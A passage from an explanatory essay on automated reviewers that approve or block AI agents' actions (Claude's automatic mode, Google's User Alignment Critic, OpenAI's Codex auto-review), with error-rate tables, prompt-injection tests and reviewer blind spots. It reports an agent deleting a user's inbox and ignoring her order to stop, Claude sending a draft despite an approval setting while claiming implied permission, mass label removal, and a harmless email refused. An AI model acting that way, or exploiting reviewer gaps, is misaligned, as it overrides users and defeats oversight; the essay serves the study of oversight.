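| The request showed a 38 beside the 39 from her receipt | That she had the facts in front of her | Either of them |

The last case is the hardest. The runner could have caught the error at a glance, and it seems reasonable to expect her to read two numbers before she spends €110. But the company knows that many people won't, and its software already has both numbers and could compare 38 with 39 on every order. A company that leaves this check to its customer should bear at least part of the cost when she misses the error.

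## When software approves instead of the user

A program that compared the 39 on the receipt with the 38 in the cart would do part of the runner's job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already run software that checks their agents' actions before they happen. In automatic review, this software, usually another model, approves or blocks an action without asking the user. Anthropic's version handles many of the approval requests that a Claude user would otherwise see, while Google's can block an action but doesn't replace the user's confirmations.

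### What each reviewer sees and decides

Claude's newer side panel still defaults to "Automatically approve", as Anthropic confirms on its safety page. Anthropic now lists the panel as available on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and on Enterprise plans where an administrator has enabled it. If a user switches to another setting, the panel keeps that setting for later sessions.

The check has access to the latest screenshot. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the check compares consequential steps, such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file, with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the check keeps blocking steps, Claude goes back to asking permission for every step.

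In every mode, Claude still asks the user before certain sensitive actions. Sending a message isn't one of them, so in the default setting, software usually decides whether Claude may send an email.

Anthropic's pages conflict on whether Claude can make purchases. The permissions guide prohibits them in every mode, but according to the announcement of the new panel, Claude asks before making one. The product page, *Claude in Chrome*, states that purchases "wait for you", which is consistent with either version. The runner should make the final decision about her shoes in both cases, but only a ban would require her to click the shop's purchase button herself.

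Google's reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, works with much less information. Parker describes it as a separate model, built with Gemini, that checks whether each action the main model has planned serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the unfiltered page, so text on a website can't reach it directly.

The Critic can approve or veto an action. If it vetoes one, it sends feedback to the main model, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user. A variant of the Critic also vets unfamiliar sites before the agent opens them. Even with these checks, Chrome asks the user about purchases, messages and sensitive sites. In August 2026, Berschadski still described the Critic's veto and explicit human approval as parts of the same design.

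Keeping web pages away from the Critic leaves it with less context than the main model, as Parker acknowledges. The runner's receipt is web content, so the Critic would not see it. If the Critic receives only the agent's proposal to add a running shoe to the cart, it has no obvious way to detect that the shoe is a size too small.

For dots, OpenAI runs a check before the agent acts, separate from the owner's Custom Rules. The owner still has to answer any request her rules trigger. Before relying on the check, she would want to know what information it uses and whether it can approve actions for her or only block them.

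OpenAI has answered those questions for a related reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that a second Codex agent approves or blocks actions that Codex tries to take outside the sandbox. The second agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. If it rejects an action, Codex receives the reason and can try something safer, but the system stops the run after repeated denials.

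OpenAI also counts auto-review among the controls it combines to run persistent agents, so its use isn't limited to short programming sessions. But a dot works in inboxes and shops, where mistakes differ from those in code. The Codex results are a reason to take automatic review seriously, but they don't measure how well the check on dots works.

### The case for letting software decide

OpenAI uses an example of 10,000 Codex actions to show how automated review reduces interruptions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of those 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

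People in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each request. At that rate, 720 requests would take more than an hour and a half. A user with only three requests has time to open the attachment and check the address. A software reviewer also checks the 700th request as thoroughly as the first, which no one can expect of a user.

People who tire of approval requests often end up with less protection than automatic review would give them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switched to a mode in which the sandbox no longer blocked anything. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any Python program. A Claude user who clicks "Allow all for this website" to stop the interruptions does something similar. Because few users read every request, automatic review should be compared with what they actually do.

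The reviewer also has a narrower job than the agent because it doesn't have to finish the user's task. OpenAI trains the agent to complete tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues say this creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

Perhaps the biggest advantage is that software can check actions the agent would never have asked about. In OpenAI's first Operator trial, the agent wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, and a policy about purchases and messages wouldn't have made it stop. A reviewer that examines every action might catch that. Anthropic promises a check on every action on its safety page, but mentions only consequential ones in the announcement. If the announcement is more accurate, something still has to recognise which actions are consequential, and the check could miss a label removal just as the user did.

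Asking the user fewer questions doesn't necessarily prevent more mistakes. Suppose an agent would ask for approval of 10,000 actions, ten of which are wrong. A user who answers every request and stops half of the wrong actions prevents five mistakes. A software reviewer that flags 90% of the wrong actions and 0.9% of the correct ones, which is close to what OpenAI measured for Codex, would flag nine wrong actions and about 90 correct ones.

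If the user decides on all 99 requests, about one in 11 is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 before, so she has far more reason to read them. But if she still stops only half the wrong ones, she prevents 4.5 mistakes, slightly fewer than without the reviewer. She has to catch more than about 56% of the wrong requests for the reviewer to help.

The result is much better if the software blocks some actions without asking her. Let d be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer flags, b the share of those that it blocks outright, and c the user's catch rate for the rest. Then:

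share of errors prevented = d × (b + (1 − b) × c)

With d = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the share is 45% if every flag becomes a question, about 68% if the software blocks half, and 90% if it blocks them all. Blocking every flagged action would also stop the 90 correct ones. That may be tolerable if the agent can find another way to do the task, as Codex does after more than half of its denials. The formula assumes that whatever the agent does next is harmless.

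### What the error rates measured

The Codex reviewer has the most detailed published results of the reviewers discussed here.

| Test | What the reviewer judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Actions outside the sandbox that users at OpenAI had approved, March 2026 | Approved 99.1% |
| Overeagerness | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security or irreversible operations | Denied 90.3% |
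| Prompt injection, three categories | Synthetic attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | Denied 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | Denied 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Complete runs by an agent | Rejected at least one action in 96.1% |

The overeagerness test comes closest to measuring how well software catches an agent's honest mistakes. Its 90.3% is far above the roughly half that people caught in most of the oversight experiments, but the comparison is too favourable to the software. OpenAI wrote or generated the cases, so they contain only the kinds of error somebody thought of. They are also about code and data, where a reviewer can often recognise danger from the command itself, which isn't possible with an order for size 38.

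According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer let through most of the injection attacks it missed because it judged them not serious enough, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed with that judgment. The 99.1% for ordinary work is also ambiguous because it measures how often the reviewer agreed with people who had already said yes. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been actions those people were wrong to approve.

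OpenAI ran the reviewer on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and found that stronger models are better at spotting risk and working out what the user wants. A newer reviewer would probably score higher. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the GPT-5.4 reviewer in some cases, and that it offers no guarantee and shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

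Yan's experiment with lay users showed no sign of the large advantage for automatic review that OpenAI's 90.3% would suggest. One group answered every request, another wrote rules, and a third had an agent under automatic review. The rule-writers blocked 14.5 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the automatic-review group and 20.1 points fewer than the people who answered every request. Automatic review therefore blocked about 54%, compared with about 60% for people deciding case by case. With some 40 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The tasks, such as email, travel and purchases, were much closer to the runner's.

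Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test of automated permission systems that uses deliberately ambiguous prompts. The systems missed some escalations, cases in which an agent goes beyond its authority. A reviewer compares an action with the user's request, so it has little basis for judgment when the request is ambiguous. The test is harder than everyday use in that its prompts are ambiguous by design, but customers also often write ambiguous requests, such as "sort out my inbox".

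Anthropic says that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check in Claude's automatic mode before release. Neither its safety page nor its permissions guide gives an error rate for the check alone. The safety page's figure of less than 0.08% covers Anthropic's whole configuration, including the model's training and the scanning of web content. The browser test of Opus 5 comes closer to isolating the check's effect, because it compared results with automatic mode on and off. But it covered only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the check would flag a wrong recipient.

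Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an error rate for the User Alignment Critic. The rates that would matter to a customer are how often it lets through an action that doesn't serve her request and how often it stops one that does.

### What a reviewer may miss

Agents and their reviewers often run on similar models. A Codex agent reviews Codex, and Google built the Critic with the same family of models as the agent it checks. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, such as misreading a faint 9 as an 8. In SusBench, the study of manipulative shopping sites, people and agents missed many of the same tricks, and two similar models could have even more of their misses in common.

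Synthetic tests can hide this problem because they measure how well a reviewer detects planted errors, while a customer depends on it to detect the errors her own agent makes. To measure that, a company would have to collect the agent's real mistakes and run the reviewer on them. The detection rate could be considerably lower, because a similar model has already missed each of those mistakes.

A reviewer may also lack the evidence it needs. Claude's check has access to the latest screenshot and compares the action with the original request. If it has no other information, the runner's order will look correct at checkout, because the request was for "the same size" and the screen shows a 38. The agent closed the receipt showing a 39 several steps earlier.

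Some of the runner's preferences don't appear on any screen. She might refuse to buy from a seller who once ignored her complaint, or not want a shop to have her mobile number. She hasn't told the agent because it never came up. A confirmation gives her a chance to notice such things, and automatic review removes that chance unless the software happens to flag the step. OpenAI designed its reviewer to approve some risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them. That avoids pointless refusals but makes the exact wording of the request more important, and lay users don't usually write requests with a reviewer in mind.

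Users may not know that an automatic reviewer is making the decision. When Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot had created an email draft despite the "Needs approval" setting, they looked at the data passing through the browser. The software had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude's explanation was that their prompt had implied permission. They concluded that an automatic reviewer had made the decision without notifying them.

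Codex made this clearer in the same tests. Its automatic review had a separate setting that was off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for one tool and leave it off for another. That would matter more to consumers than to programmers, since a consumer might let software approve calendar entries but want to read every email herself.

Automatic checks can also block actions the user wants. ChatGPT refused to send a harmless email that the researchers had written themselves, because its wording resembled an attack. A customer in that position can't argue with the automatic reviewer, but she can send the email herself, and having to do that is a smaller loss than an unwanted message going out.

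Claude's automatic mode also uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes. Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot used in the check, and that screenshot might show the runner's inbox.

### One sentence in four settings

A company might write in a safety document that "the user confirms purchases and messages," then change the default setting without changing that sentence. A Claude subscriber who used to approve plans may now have a panel in which software approves most steps, even though she did not choose the change and the model is the same. Anyone relying on the sentence has to check what it means in each setting.

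With **step-by-step approval**, the sentence can be literally true. The agent shows the runner her order and asks for approval, then does the same with her email to the shop. The sentence becomes false whenever the agent fails to recognise a purchase or a message, so its truth depends on confirmation recall. It can also be true even if the user approves every mistake.

**Plan approval.** The runner agrees to a plan with the steps "order the shoes" and "email the shop if they are out of stock". She has confirmed that she wants a purchase and perhaps a message, but she hasn't seen the shoes' price or size, or the text of the email. If the agent stops again at the checkout, as Google's is meant to, that second stop makes the company's claim true. Without it, the company should claim only that the user approves the plan.

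In Claude's default setting, software reviews an ordinary email and the user hears about it only if something looks unsafe, so the sentence is wrong about messages. It is right about purchases if Claude asks the user about them or leaves them to her. It would be more accurate to say that software checks messages and the user completes or approves purchases. Automatic review also makes confirmation recall a misleading measure, because an agent that rarely asks would score badly even if the reviewer stopped every bad email.

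Suppose a dot, an always-on agent, finds the runner's shoes on sale at three in the morning and tries to order them, then email the shop about delivery. She is asleep and can't confirm either action. A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet has to wait, because the payment network issues no token without her approval. The email may have no such barrier. It waits if a rule blocks it, or if OpenAI's confirmation policy requires her approval and the dot follows that policy. If an automatic check can approve the email instead, the sentence is false all night.

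Waiting for the user's approval also causes problems. By seven o'clock the runner may have six requests on her phone from tasks the dot started while she slept. She didn't see the steps that led to them, and she has little time to review them before her train. The sale may also have ended at six, so the software has to check that the shop will still accept the order on the terms shown to her.

Telling an agent to wait for confirmation may not be enough by itself. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she saw this and told it to. An owner who was asleep wouldn't find out until morning, so she would need the limit to be in software that the agent can't ignore.

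| Setting | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | Confirmation recall for the same model and policy; catch rates from experiments, as a rough guide | Catch rates for the product's own requests, among customers who have already approved hundreds of correct ones |
| Plan approval | Confirmation recall, if the agent still stops before it pays or sends | How often users spot a misunderstanding in a plan; how often the agent departs from the plan without asking |
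| Automatic review | Attack tests with the same reviewer switched on | How many of the agent's own mistakes the reviewer flags; how often users wrongly overrule it |
| Always-on agent, owner asleep | Proof that software withholds an action until she approves, as Wallet does with payments; OpenAI's tests of dots over a series of tasks | What the agent does when nobody answers; catch rates for requests that pile up overnight; whether the approved action is still the same by morning |
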